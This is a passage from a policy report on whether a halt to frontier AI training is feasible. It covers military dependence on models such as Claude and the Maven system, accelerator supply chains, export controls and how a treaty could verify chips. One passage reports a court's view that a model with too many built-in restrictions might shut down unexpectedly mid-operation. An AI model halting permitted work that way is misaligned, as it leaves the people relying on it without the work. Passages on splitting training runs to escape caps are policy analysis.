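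The Pentagon told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", and repeated the statement to MeriTalk for *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The statement may not cover every use. When CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In May he had described Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws, as a separate matter for the whole government.

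Claude could still return. An appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision on 25 September, but Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. In November, the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

### Switching supplier and doing without

The Pentagon's experience shows how hard it was to switch AI suppliers. It does not show how American forces would manage without a frontier model, because Claude stayed in use while its replacements arrived. The replacements were good enough that the war did not depend on one company's model, although accounts of their quality differ. Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, much faster. In the spring, one contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often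 gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

The removal gives only limited evidence of how having no such model would affect the work. One official told Reuters that staff had gone back to searching some large data sets by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Programmers who lost Claude Code were frustrated. These people described slower work rather than failed operations, but they had lost only one tool. If every language model had disappeared in the first week of the war, a lot of analysis would again have taken days.

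Judges have taken that danger seriously. When the appeals court declined to intervene early, it referred to "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In its September ruling, the majority accepted that a model with too many built-in restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and make an operation fail, Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

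A pause in frontier training would not cause that kind of sudden loss, since every existing model could keep running. The harm would come more slowly, as the models troops use fell behind the frontier. Michael thinks it was a mistake to rely on a single model for this reason, because its maker might have failed to keep up and left American troops with something second-rate. That is a good argument against pausing alone, but a much weaker one against a pause that rivals also observe, since the frontier would stop moving for them too.

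A pause would spare the armed forces a recurring problem. Kahn warned that people who had learned to spot Claude's typical mistakes might miss the different ones its replacement made. The armed forces face a version of this problem whenever a new model arrives, which now happens every few months.

The reliance is also recent. *Techno-Optimism, Geopolitics, and the Future of AI* (Buchanan, Christenson and colleagues, 2024) summarises a January 2024 workshop at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which concluded that it was too early to say what language models could do for national security and that technical faults would keep the US government from integrating them into such work. Anthropic says Claude was on classified networks five months after the workshop. This rapid change suggests that today's level of dependence may not last. It also means that the American armed forces worked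 almost entirely without these models in 2023, when nobody considered them helpless.

### What Maven adds

Much military AI is far older than Claude. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* traces it to the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, a program that helped American forces plan transport and supplies in the 1990s. Project Maven, the forerunner of the Maven Smart System, began in 2017 by using neural networks to recognise objects in surveillance data. Both are examples of narrow AI, meaning software made for one kind of task. It usually needs far less compute than a frontier model and often runs on a small chip.

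The Pentagon's Maven Smart System now combines narrow AI with language models and a lot of ordinary data handling. It brings together satellite images, troop records, supply information and objects detected in drone video (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026). The Pentagon has agreed to spend up to nearly $1.3 billion on it through 2029.

The number of Maven Smart System users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps had only about 5,500 users in the summer, but since 1 October every Marine Corps command has been able to get accounts for its authorised staff.

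Officials credit Maven with much of the pace of the Iran war. They say it helped American forces find and strike more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, as UA.News reported in *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*, and 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 500 a day at first and about 320 a day afterwards. The system also processes around six million pages of text a day, more than a staff of analysts could read.

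These totals don't separate the contribution of language models from that of image recognition, or from the benefit of having all the data in one place, or show how many targets American forces would have struck without Maven. Stanley was worried afterwards about supply chains rather than speed in choosing targets. He asked whether the United States had the supply chains to keep up such a campaign for months or years, and said the Pentagon was not yet good at connecting the data needed to find out. A better frontier model might help a little with connecting that data, but the missiles would still have to be manufactured.

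Maven is a clearer case of Collingridge's entrenchment than Claude was. Stanley says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, so people who lost it might have nothing to go back to. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make it a permanent programme by the end of the financial year. Yet Maven kept working while the Pentagon was changing the models inside it. The armed forces depend much more on the platform than on any one model, and a pause would leave both in place.

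### GenAI.mil and its limits

Most American military staff who use a frontier model use it at a desk. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives staff secure versions of commercial AI tools. It started with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok around the end of August, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (2026).

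Michael says the Pentagon had only 80,000 AI users in December. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that GenAI.mil had more than 1.2 million users by April. It also reported Michael's claim in June that 1.5 million of the Pentagon's 3.5 million people were using AI every day. In September, the site had more than two million users in one week (Graham, 2026).

The claim about daily use is doubtful, at least for the first half of the year. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon) reported 1.6 million users and "tens of millions" of prompts in the first six months. Even 100 million prompts would be only about 60 per person, or two to three a week. Many people joined partway through, so the true rate was somewhat higher, but most users were probably occasional.

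Some of the US Army's AI tools matter more than others. Soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division helped build an agent that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Another agent cut the time to file an incident report from 20 minutes to 90 seconds. The Army also has a chatbot that tells recruiters which waiver an applicant needs. If it stopped working, they would have to look in the manual or ask a colleague.

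An official who spoke to Vincent in September warned against overselling all this. The official pays for Claude at home and said 20 minutes with it there could replace four hours of work on government systems. At work, GenAI.mil couldn't read the official's inbox or connect to other software, and the official couldn't build agents. Other Pentagon staff can, and the department counts hundreds of thousands of agents that they have deployed. Access seems to vary a lot between offices.

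If the official is roughly right, the Pentagon could get much more out of the models it already has. The obstacles are permissions, connections between systems, and people. A report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, found that in February the division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts (Military Times, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026). By April the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its own plan for using AI responsibly. A pause in frontier training would give it time to catch up.

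Compute is another bottleneck. James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said in September that the Pentagon can't use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data. He wants Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a programme to build government-owned data centres and smaller units that troops could use near the front. So a limit on the total number of accelerators could hurt the armed forces much sooner than a limit on frontier training would.

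### American strategy, money and weapons

Hegseth's AI Acceleration Strategy, signed on 9 January 2026, said that moving too slowly had become riskier than moving imperfectly. But according to The Cipher Brief, funding for it did not follow.

The share of the defence budget that goes on AI depends heavily on what one counts as AI spending. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with four AI companies, including Anthropic, for up to $200 million each. Together these come to less than a tenth of one per cent of the $1.1 trillion base budget it has requested for 2027. Maven's contract, worth up to nearly $1.3 billion over several years, is also small by Pentagon standards. Low spending doesn't prove low dependence, because an army can come to rely on something cheap.

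The large sums are for autonomous weapons. The American administration sought nearly $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in 2027, about 3.6 per cent of a planned $1.5 trillion in defence spending. The Belfer Center cites an estimate that global military spending on AI was $9.2 billion in 2023 and would reach $38.8 billion by 2028. The American request and the global estimate must cover different things, and much of the American money would presumably buy drones rather than AI models.

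The Pentagon may not get the money it requested for drones. The request was part of a bill that analysts think probably won't pass after the Democrats' victory in November, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, a newsletter on defence technology. One analyst thinks Congress could cut the drone programme to a fraction of the request, though drones have supporters in both parties. The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would presumably make the programme harder to reverse once officers had built careers there.

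Little military use of AI depends directly on frontier models. The Cipher Brief reports that the Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so it can't build them into weapons, sensors or field equipment. An enemy would try to cut that connection early in a war. In March, the Army announced a project to develop AI that keeps working when communications fail, but the project is at an early stage. OpenAI's contracts also forbid using its models to direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

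For now, an American drone that loses contact with its base has to rely on narrow AI. That could change, because developers keep making smaller models more capable, and a future drone might carry something like today's frontier models.

### China

American intelligence agencies called China "the most capable competitor" in AI in their annual threat assessment of March 2026. They think Beijing aims to overtake the United States as the leading AI power by 2030. According to The Cipher Brief, they also describe China as deploying autonomous drones quickly, writing drone swarms into its military doctrine, and drawing civilian AI companies into the modernisation of the People's Liberation Army.

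China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has made AI central to its plans. In 2020 it officially adopted "intelligentization", the use of AI and other advanced technologies throughout the force, as part of Xi Jinping's goal of modernising the military by 2035. Buchanan and colleagues explain that its doctrine treats war largely as a contest over information, in which the side that processes data and makes decisions faster should win. This doctrine gives the PLA reason to value language models as well as drones.

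The known military uses of Chinese frontier models are modest, and China's plans alone do not show that its forces depend on advanced AI. The Belfer Center describes researchers at Xi'an Technological University who used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, found that DeepSeek had become part of the PLA's effort to modernise its healthcare. Neither use resembles what Claude did in the Iran war. The PLA may well have more important uses that it keeps secret, and it has not fought a recent war in which outsiders could have seen them.

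The participants in the Livermore workshop were wary of judging China's progress by the usual measures, such as spending, patents and published papers, because the Communist Party has an interest in inflating its successes. They thought that China, Russia and the United States all had trouble fitting AI into their armed forces. China's advantage was that its leaders could order people to adopt a technology and that its laws obliged companies to help the security services when asked.

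China is less vulnerable than the United States to a break with an AI supplier like the Pentagon's with Anthropic. A Chinese company would find it very hard to refuse the PLA, and DeepSeek releases open-weight models, so the PLA can run its own copies. Those copies would also keep working during a pause.

A pause could still affect the balance between the United States and China. Aaron Estes, a former US defence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are "good enough", the advantage passes to whoever deploys them faster, has better operational data and is more willing to use them. If both sides stopped frontier training, they would compete on those things instead. Estes sees that as a danger for the United States. But American forces have just used Maven in a war and collected a great deal of operational data, while the PLA has not, so it isn't obvious that China would gain.

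### Russia

Russia relies on frontier AI the least of the three. Buchanan and colleagues describe its approach as "more evolutionary than revolutionary". In early 2024 the workshop's panel on Russia and China saw little sign that Russia had integrated AI into its forces. Its efforts with uncrewed vehicles, command systems and cyber operations in Ukraine had seen limited success, though it had shown it could adapt during combat.

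That judgement is nearly three years old, and the war has changed considerably since. Jamming gives both sides a strong reason to put AI on board their drones. But a drone that can follow its target without an operator needs only a camera, a small chip and a model trained to recognise vehicles or people, not a model that can write software or summarise a thousand reports.

Buchanan and colleagues point to Russia's large store of data from the war, which developers could use to train and improve military models, including Chinese ones. For narrow AI, good battlefield data may matter more than access to the largest computing clusters.

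Ukraine's experience also suggests that an army can do a lot without frontier models. The Belfer Center credits Palantir's software with combining commercial satellite images and classified intelligence to find Russian troops around Kherson, which allowed Ukraine to strike them precisely from long range. Ukraine retook the city in November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Russia's main weakness is its dependence on other countries. Workshop participants worried that third countries were supplying Russia and China with machinery and know-how despite American export controls. Losing access to foreign chips would hurt Russia's drone production much more than a pause in frontier training would. The participants also expected Russia to act as a "second mover", waiting for others to develop a technology and then copying it at a fraction of the cost. Open-weight models suit this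 strategy very well, but if the United States and China stopped making better models, Russia would soon have much less to copy.

### What a pause would touch

If the United States and China agreed to stop training more capable frontier models but kept everything they had, the effects would vary greatly from one military function to another.

| Function | AI it mainly uses | Effect of a pause in frontier training |
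|---|---|---|
| Steering drones and recognising targets on board | Narrow AI on small chips | None directly |
| Planning transport, supplies and maintenance | Narrow AI, with some language models | Existing tools keep running and can still improve |
| Analysing intelligence and proposing targets | Image recognition and frontier language models | Current models keep running, but better ones don't arrive |
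| Office work and programming | Frontier language models | The same, with many gains still available from wider use |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Frontier models | The largest effect, because new models can find flaws that older ones miss |

Cyber operations are the strongest example of military dependence on the most advanced AI models. In April 2026 Anthropic limited an early version of Mythos to about 50 partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Michael called Mythos a "national security moment". Armed forces take years to absorb a better model in most other areas, but a country could use a better hacking model within days, without buying new weapons or retraining troops.

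A country that paused AI development alone for longer than its lead would risk its rival finding the security flaws in its networks first. If both paused, neither would get the next major improvement in cyber attack or defence, but both could keep using current models to repair their software. This might help defenders by giving them time to fix the flaws that current models can find before a better model finds more.

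A low cap on all training, like the one in the draft treaty, would also make it harder for armed forces to adapt models to their own data, but a limit on only the largest training runs would not.

Graham reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer answered the calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". That would fairly describe an order to switch off Maven in the middle of a war, but not a pause in training, which would leave the United States with Maven, GenAI.mil, all its drones and every model it runs today. It would give up the next model, but the Pentagon would probably need years to make full use of the current ones, except in cyber operations.

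## Whether advanced AI can be separated from ordinary electronics and infrastructure

A pause that kept Maven, hospital software and chatbots running would have to stop the use of AI accelerators to train new models while factories kept making ordinary chips. Whether governments could do this depends on where the manufacturing of AI accelerators diverges from that of ordinary chips, and on whether a data centre can stop training while still running finished models.

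### From lithography machine to data centre

AI accelerators are made using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print features smaller than a virus onto silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines. Nvidia, Google and Amazon design accelerators but send the designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all the world's supply, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Most of TSMC's factories are in Taiwan.

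Up to this point, an accelerator and the main processor of a new phone are made in the same way. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90 per cent of the world's capacity to make the most advanced processors, and that accelerators used only about 12 per cent of that capacity in 2025. Other uses included phones, PCs and networking equipment.

The manufacturing of AI accelerators and phones diverges at the memory. An accelerator needs data much faster than a phone does, so manufacturers stack memory chips to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC then mounts the HBM beside the processor on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a form of packaging called CoWoS. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that manufacturers produce HBM and CoWoS packaging almost exclusively for AI. The shares in the table are for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest American designers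 of accelerators.

| Step | Companies that do it | Share of 2025 output used for accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | No separate share, as the same machines print phone and PC chips |
| Advanced processors | Mostly TSMC | About 12% |
| High-bandwidth memory | Mostly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | More than 90% |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | More than 80% |

Governments could limit the supply of AI accelerators by limiting high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or CoWoS packaging, with little effect on phone makers. Phone makers might even benefit, because the companies that make HBM also make memory for phones, cars and games consoles, and demand from AI pushed up the price of that memory in 2025.

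A limit on lithography machines or TSMC's factories would be much less targeted, because it would reduce the supply of every advanced chip. AI's share of advanced processors is likely to rise, since Nvidia's newest accelerators are moving to a more advanced manufacturing process. A company can build an accelerator without HBM if it accepts slower memory, as Huawei appears to be doing in China.

### How much hardware there is

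The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million accelerators by the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship another 5.9 million in 2026, with as much computing power as 23 million of its older H100s. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs records that about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

The largest known AI data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI estimates that it has the equivalent of 1.475 million Nvidia H100 chips and draws 1,246 megawatts. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has the equivalent of about a million H100s. The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

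Training a frontier model doesn't require a site of that size. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated in February that the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ operations. At the speed assumed in setting the draft treaty's limits, 10,000 H100s could do that in about four months, and Colossus 2 could do it in 19 hours. The largest runs are probably several times bigger by now, because their compute has been growing about fivefold a year. Even so, a cap that covered only the ten or twenty largest sites would miss many others that could train a model close to the frontier.

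### Telling military AI from civilian AI

Separating accelerators from phone chips doesn't separate military AI from civilian AI. In *The GPT Dilemma*, Hickey (2024), who worked at OpenAI, applies Vaynman and Volpe's idea of distinguishability to four stages in the life of a general-purpose model, to find where an observer could still tell military and civilian AI apart.

The inputs to an AI system reveal little about whether it is for civilian or military use. Hickey rates algorithms "very low" for distinguishability, data "low" and compute "low/medium", since the same chips can simulate the climate or a military campaign. The data used to adapt a trained model reveals more than the text it was first trained on. Labelled pictures of missile launchers, for example, would be hard to pass off as civilian data.

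The more a trained model can do, the harder it is to classify as civilian or military. A model that helps doctors with diagnosis could also help medics decide which wounded soldiers to treat first.

An AI model's military purpose becomes visible when someone builds the model into a physical system. Hickey rates this visibility "high" for hardware and "medium" for software. In 2009 Vladimir Putin supported an American plan to deploy the Aegis missile-defence system in the Black Sea, because its interceptors would have been little use against Russian missiles. Observers could tell whom the system was meant for from its physical limits, but they might not be able to do so with a more general AI model.

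The last stage is deployment, where separation depends on whether soldiers and civilians use different models. Hickey thought in July 2024 that military use of general-purpose models was still very limited. Since then the Pentagon has adopted versions of the chatbots that civilians use, so soldiers and civilians now use largely the same models for office work and intelligence analysis.

Hickey concludes that limits on weapons are more practical than limits on models. That makes sense if the aim is to restrain military AI. To slow frontier AI development, governments would need to know whether a computing cluster was training a large model or only running one, regardless of whether the purpose was military.

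### Can inference continue while training stops?

Frontier AI companies use most of their compute for something other than training the next model. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between serving users and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI also compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs took less than half of the research compute at each company. If that held for OpenAI in 2025, its final runs used less than a quarter of its total compute.

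A ban on large training runs would still let OpenAI legally use most of its accelerators, including for experiments that improve the next model.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) would let inference continue during a halt unless an existing model was very dangerous or could produce one that was. The treaty, whose drafters also work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would do the same. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 accelerators, but a few can run it afterwards. Governments can find the large clusters more easily, so Barnett wants them to act before anybody trains a model that they would need to stop people from running.

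Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve models' reasoning, blurs the boundary between training and inference. A model tries a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Most of the computation goes into making the attempts, which is ordinary inference. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that accelerators reach only 5 to 20 per cent of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35 per cent in the first stage of training.

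If a cap on compute counted only training, a developer could do nearly all the work outside it. For example, the developer could spend three months having a model solve programming problems, save the best solutions, and then train on them for a day. A sensible cap would also count the compute used to produce the solutions, but then somebody would have to know how a model's answers are later used.

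The other development is that reasoning models do better when they run for longer. A model could therefore become more useful as accelerators became more plentiful, even if nobody changed its parameters. Barnett replies that if dangerous results required a lot of inference, they might be possible only on large clusters that inspectors were already watching.

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million AI agents at once, using frontier models. If 1 per cent of them worked on AI research, that would be at least 330,000 agents, compared with the 5,000 or so technical staff whom the treaty's drafters counted at the top AI companies. The comparison exaggerates how much research the agents could do, because a problem can't always be divided among more workers, and many experiments need accelerators too. But a limit on training would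 be much weaker if it allowed an unlimited number of agents to do research.

Hardware may eventually make this separation easier. Hickey cites researchers who expect to be able to distinguish chips made for inference from chips made for training. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the past year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, which suggests that designers are already building for inference. However, reinforcement learning, which is a training method, would still run well on inference chips.

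Inference could continue during a halt, but whether the halt stopped AI from improving would depend on how capable the models were when it began and on whether anyone limited their use in AI research.

### Chinese chips and American export controls

A limit on accelerators also depends on who can make them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer, will produce about 1.5 million in 2026. Each is much less powerful than Nvidia's latest, and their combined computing power would equal that of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 per cent of the computing power Nvidia produces.

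High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main bottleneck in Huawei's production of AI accelerators. Many of the accelerators it made in 2025 contained processors from TSMC and HBM from Samsung or SK Hynix, which Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then used only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as China produced that year would raise the figure to only about 11 per cent.

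Huawei is responding to controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by making half of its 2026 accelerators with slower memory, probably similar to the kind used in phones. These chips are better suited to the first stage of inference, in which a model processes the user's request, than to the stage in which it generates the reply. Controls on HBM therefore leave China some capacity to run models, because ordinary electronics offers a partial way around them.

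American restrictions on lithography machines will keep SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, well behind TSMC until at least the end of the decade. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking layers of circuitry, but its first accelerator built this way is due in 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* claims that even a hundredfold increase in output by 2027 would still leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. That looks exaggerated, because on Epoch AI's figures a 26-fold increase would match what Nvidia makes this year.

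Export controls restrict how many experiments Chinese companies can run and how many customers they can serve, but they probably can't prevent one large training run. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is little more than 5 per cent of Colossus 2, but in theory it could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks, though it would take longer in practice because Huawei's software is less mature.

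It is less clear how far Chinese developers have moved to Chinese chips for training. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, Reuters reported that the company had used Huawei chips for some of the training. Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that "training" covers both the expensive first stage and cheaper later ones, and that Huawei did not say in its statement which stages had used its chips.

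Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought American AI chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI compute in China.

The US government has also loosened its export rules. Since 15 January 2026 it has reviewed applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. The seller must show that the computing power it exports won't exceed half of what it ships to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. It must also confirm that the chips won't go to restricted military users, and list any customers in China and certain other countries who will use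 them remotely. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

Chinese companies can also rent computing power in data centres that others own. Exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to ship advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world, a requirement the Commerce Department repeated in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, but this left Chinese companies free to rent. The remote-access rule of November 2026 is meant to stop them from doing so in countries such as Malaysia. It will be harder to enforce than a ban on shipments, since no chip crosses a border and the data centre's owner has to find out who is behind each customer.

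The rule also has a drawback for anyone who wants a joint slowdown later. Barnett recommends that governments encourage companies to rent compute rather than buy it, because rented chips stay in a small number of large data centres that are easy to track. A Chinese developer that can't rent in Malaysia has more reason to buy chips from Huawei or smugglers. Washington gains a delay now but may lose track of some of China's compute, and it is too early to say which matters more.

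### When a run needs fewer chips

Better methods and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If they reduce it by a factor of *g* each year, a training run that needs C operations today will need C/*g*ⁿ after *n* years.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess for *g* is 10, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between 2 and 50. The table starts from a run of 10²⁶ operations and shows how long it would be before the run fell below the draft treaty's ban at 10²⁴, before 16 H100s could complete it in about four months, and before a single H100 could do the same.

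| *g* | Operations needed after 1 year | Years until below 10²⁴ | Years until 16 H100s are enough | Years until one H100 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 | 9.3 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 10²⁵ | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

Ho's best guess is that someone with a cluster small enough to escape the treaty could match a recent frontier model in under three years. About a year later, a single H100 would be enough, which has about as much computing power as a handful of good gaming cards. At that point, AI could no longer be separated from ordinary electronics, at least for models as capable as today's.

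How soon this happens depends on *g*, which nobody knows well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also arrived at a median of about 10, but its estimates ranged from 2 to 400, and it describes the method as quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly later developers reach a level that others have already reached. At the other extreme, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* gets 1.6 with data and model size held fixed, which leaves out much of what developers do to save compute.

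The rate at which AI gets cheaper to use is a separate measure from these. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling five- to tenfold a year, but part of the decline comes from better chips and competition between sellers. Lower prices benefit customers and may help agents do more research, but they don't mean that anyone can train the model with fewer chips.

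A halt might also reduce *g*, because gains that depend on larger runs would stop if runs stopped growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many of the measured gains may come from using more compute, because some methods help more in larger runs. Ho gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in a run of 3 × 10¹⁶.

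Ho doesn't think this settles the matter, because the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ operations and applying the result to frontier models requires a lot of extrapolation. Models also improved over the year before Ho wrote without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. One way to get better data is distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute. But distillation requires a better model to copy, so during a halt it would help stragglers catch up with the frontier more than it would help anyone move beyond it.

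Barnett concludes that governments would need some restrictions on research to make a halt last more than a few months. Otherwise they would have to keep lowering the cap and registering smaller clusters. Limiting the compute available for experiments would also help, since researchers need compute to test new methods.

Developers could also split one training run between many small clusters in different places. Frontier companies and smaller groups still publish research on how to do this efficiently. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unregistered clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the unusual traffic such a run might produce, but admits that a competent adversary might hide that traffic.

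### Models that nobody can take back

The parameters of the leading open-weight models take up about a terabyte, so a copy fits on an ordinary portable drive, and restricting hardware would not recover it. Even if a developer never released a model, it may be impossible to prove that the model was deleted. Barnett explains that training leaves copies on many chips, and that the developer could have taken another copy before monitoring began.

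Governments have only one chance to control a model that is too dangerous to release. If they missed it, they would have to find every small cluster able to run the model.

### Power grids, banks and telephone networks

"AI in critical infrastructure" covers both software that gives advice and software that acts by itself. Power companies mostly use the first kind. Their models forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms, and engineers use the forecasts to decide which power stations to run. Equipment that must act within a fraction of a second, such as a relay that disconnects a damaged line, generally follows fixed rules and does not use AI.

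Banks let software act alone more often. A fraud filter can refuse a card payment before anyone reviews it, and trading programs buy and sell shares without human approval. Banks usually use language models for work less directly involved in moving money, such as summarising documents and answering customers. Telephone companies' software can move traffic between masts or turn off equipment on a quiet night on its own, but people usually decide what to do about a predicted fault.

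Most AI that acts on its own in these industries is narrow, so a cap on large training runs wouldn't stop a bank from updating its fraud filter. Frontier models mainly give advice, and a halt would leave existing ones in place.

The line between advanced AI and ordinary infrastructure is becoming less clear as companies enable language models to carry out tasks. An agent that changes a network's settings, rather than just recommending changes, is controlling infrastructure. Operators would want to be able to correct its faults during a halt. The draft treaty leaves some room for this by allowing limited further training of existing models.

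A halt would be much more disruptive if inspectors couldn't tell training from inference. Barnett's last resort in that case is to switch off or disconnect the accelerators while inspectors from rival countries confirm that they have no power. Every service running on the accelerators would stop. This is a good reason to develop monitoring that can distinguish the two before it is needed. It is also a good reason for operators of important services to keep a way of working without AI, which the Carnegie Endowment study of infrastructure recommends for other reasons.

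### How much money depends on it

Investors would lose more from a halt than users would. Epoch AI estimates that spending on data centres and other AI equipment is approaching $1 trillion a year. In June it projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or use up their savings to keep building.

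AI developers' spending has grown even faster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. AI has also made TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix the three most valuable companies in Asia, excluding state-owned firms. A fall in orders would therefore hurt Taiwan and South Korea as well as the United States, where data-centre construction has supported much of the recent economic growth.

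Much of this investment is based on the expectation that models will keep improving, as Barnett notes. If governments stopped frontier training, companies would probably cancel some orders for chips and buildings, and share prices would fall before anyone lost access to a service.

Existing data centres would remain worth running. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip but only $0.9 billion a year to operate, so an owner who had already built one would have a strong incentive to keep selling inference. The accelerators might also stay useful for longer, because nobody would be replacing them to train a bigger model. That would benefit companies that own accelerators but reduce Nvidia's sales.

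How far accelerator orders fell during a halt would depend on why companies were buying them. If companies mainly wanted to serve a growing number of customers, they would still need many accelerators. If customers and lenders were paying for today's models mostly because they expected much better ones, orders could fall sharply. The amount at risk is also growing, because the computing capacity that companies add each quarter has been increasing about 2.5-fold a year.

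## Whether limits can be checked in time and without exposing military secrets

Governments that accepted the disadvantages of a halt would want to know that their rivals had halted too, and to learn of any cheating while they could still respond. To check a limit on training, they would need to know which chips exist, where they are and what they are running.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work of checking limits on AI into three jobs. Inspectors have to follow new chips from the factory to a monitored site, find existing chips that their owners have not declared, and make sure that monitored chips do no forbidden work. The paper compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds that they focus mostly on monitored chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect an agreement to fail first at finding undeclared chips.

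### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to control, because few companies can make them. If tracking them from the factory failed, governments could halt production. Nobody can build a secret factory for frontier chips today, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that to remain true for some years.

Existing chips are harder to track. Of the roughly 20 million accelerators in the world, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's survey of data centres, which looked only for large ones, has located about 15 per cent of the total. A treaty would require owners to declare where the remaining chips are, and inspectors would then have to look for any left undeclared.

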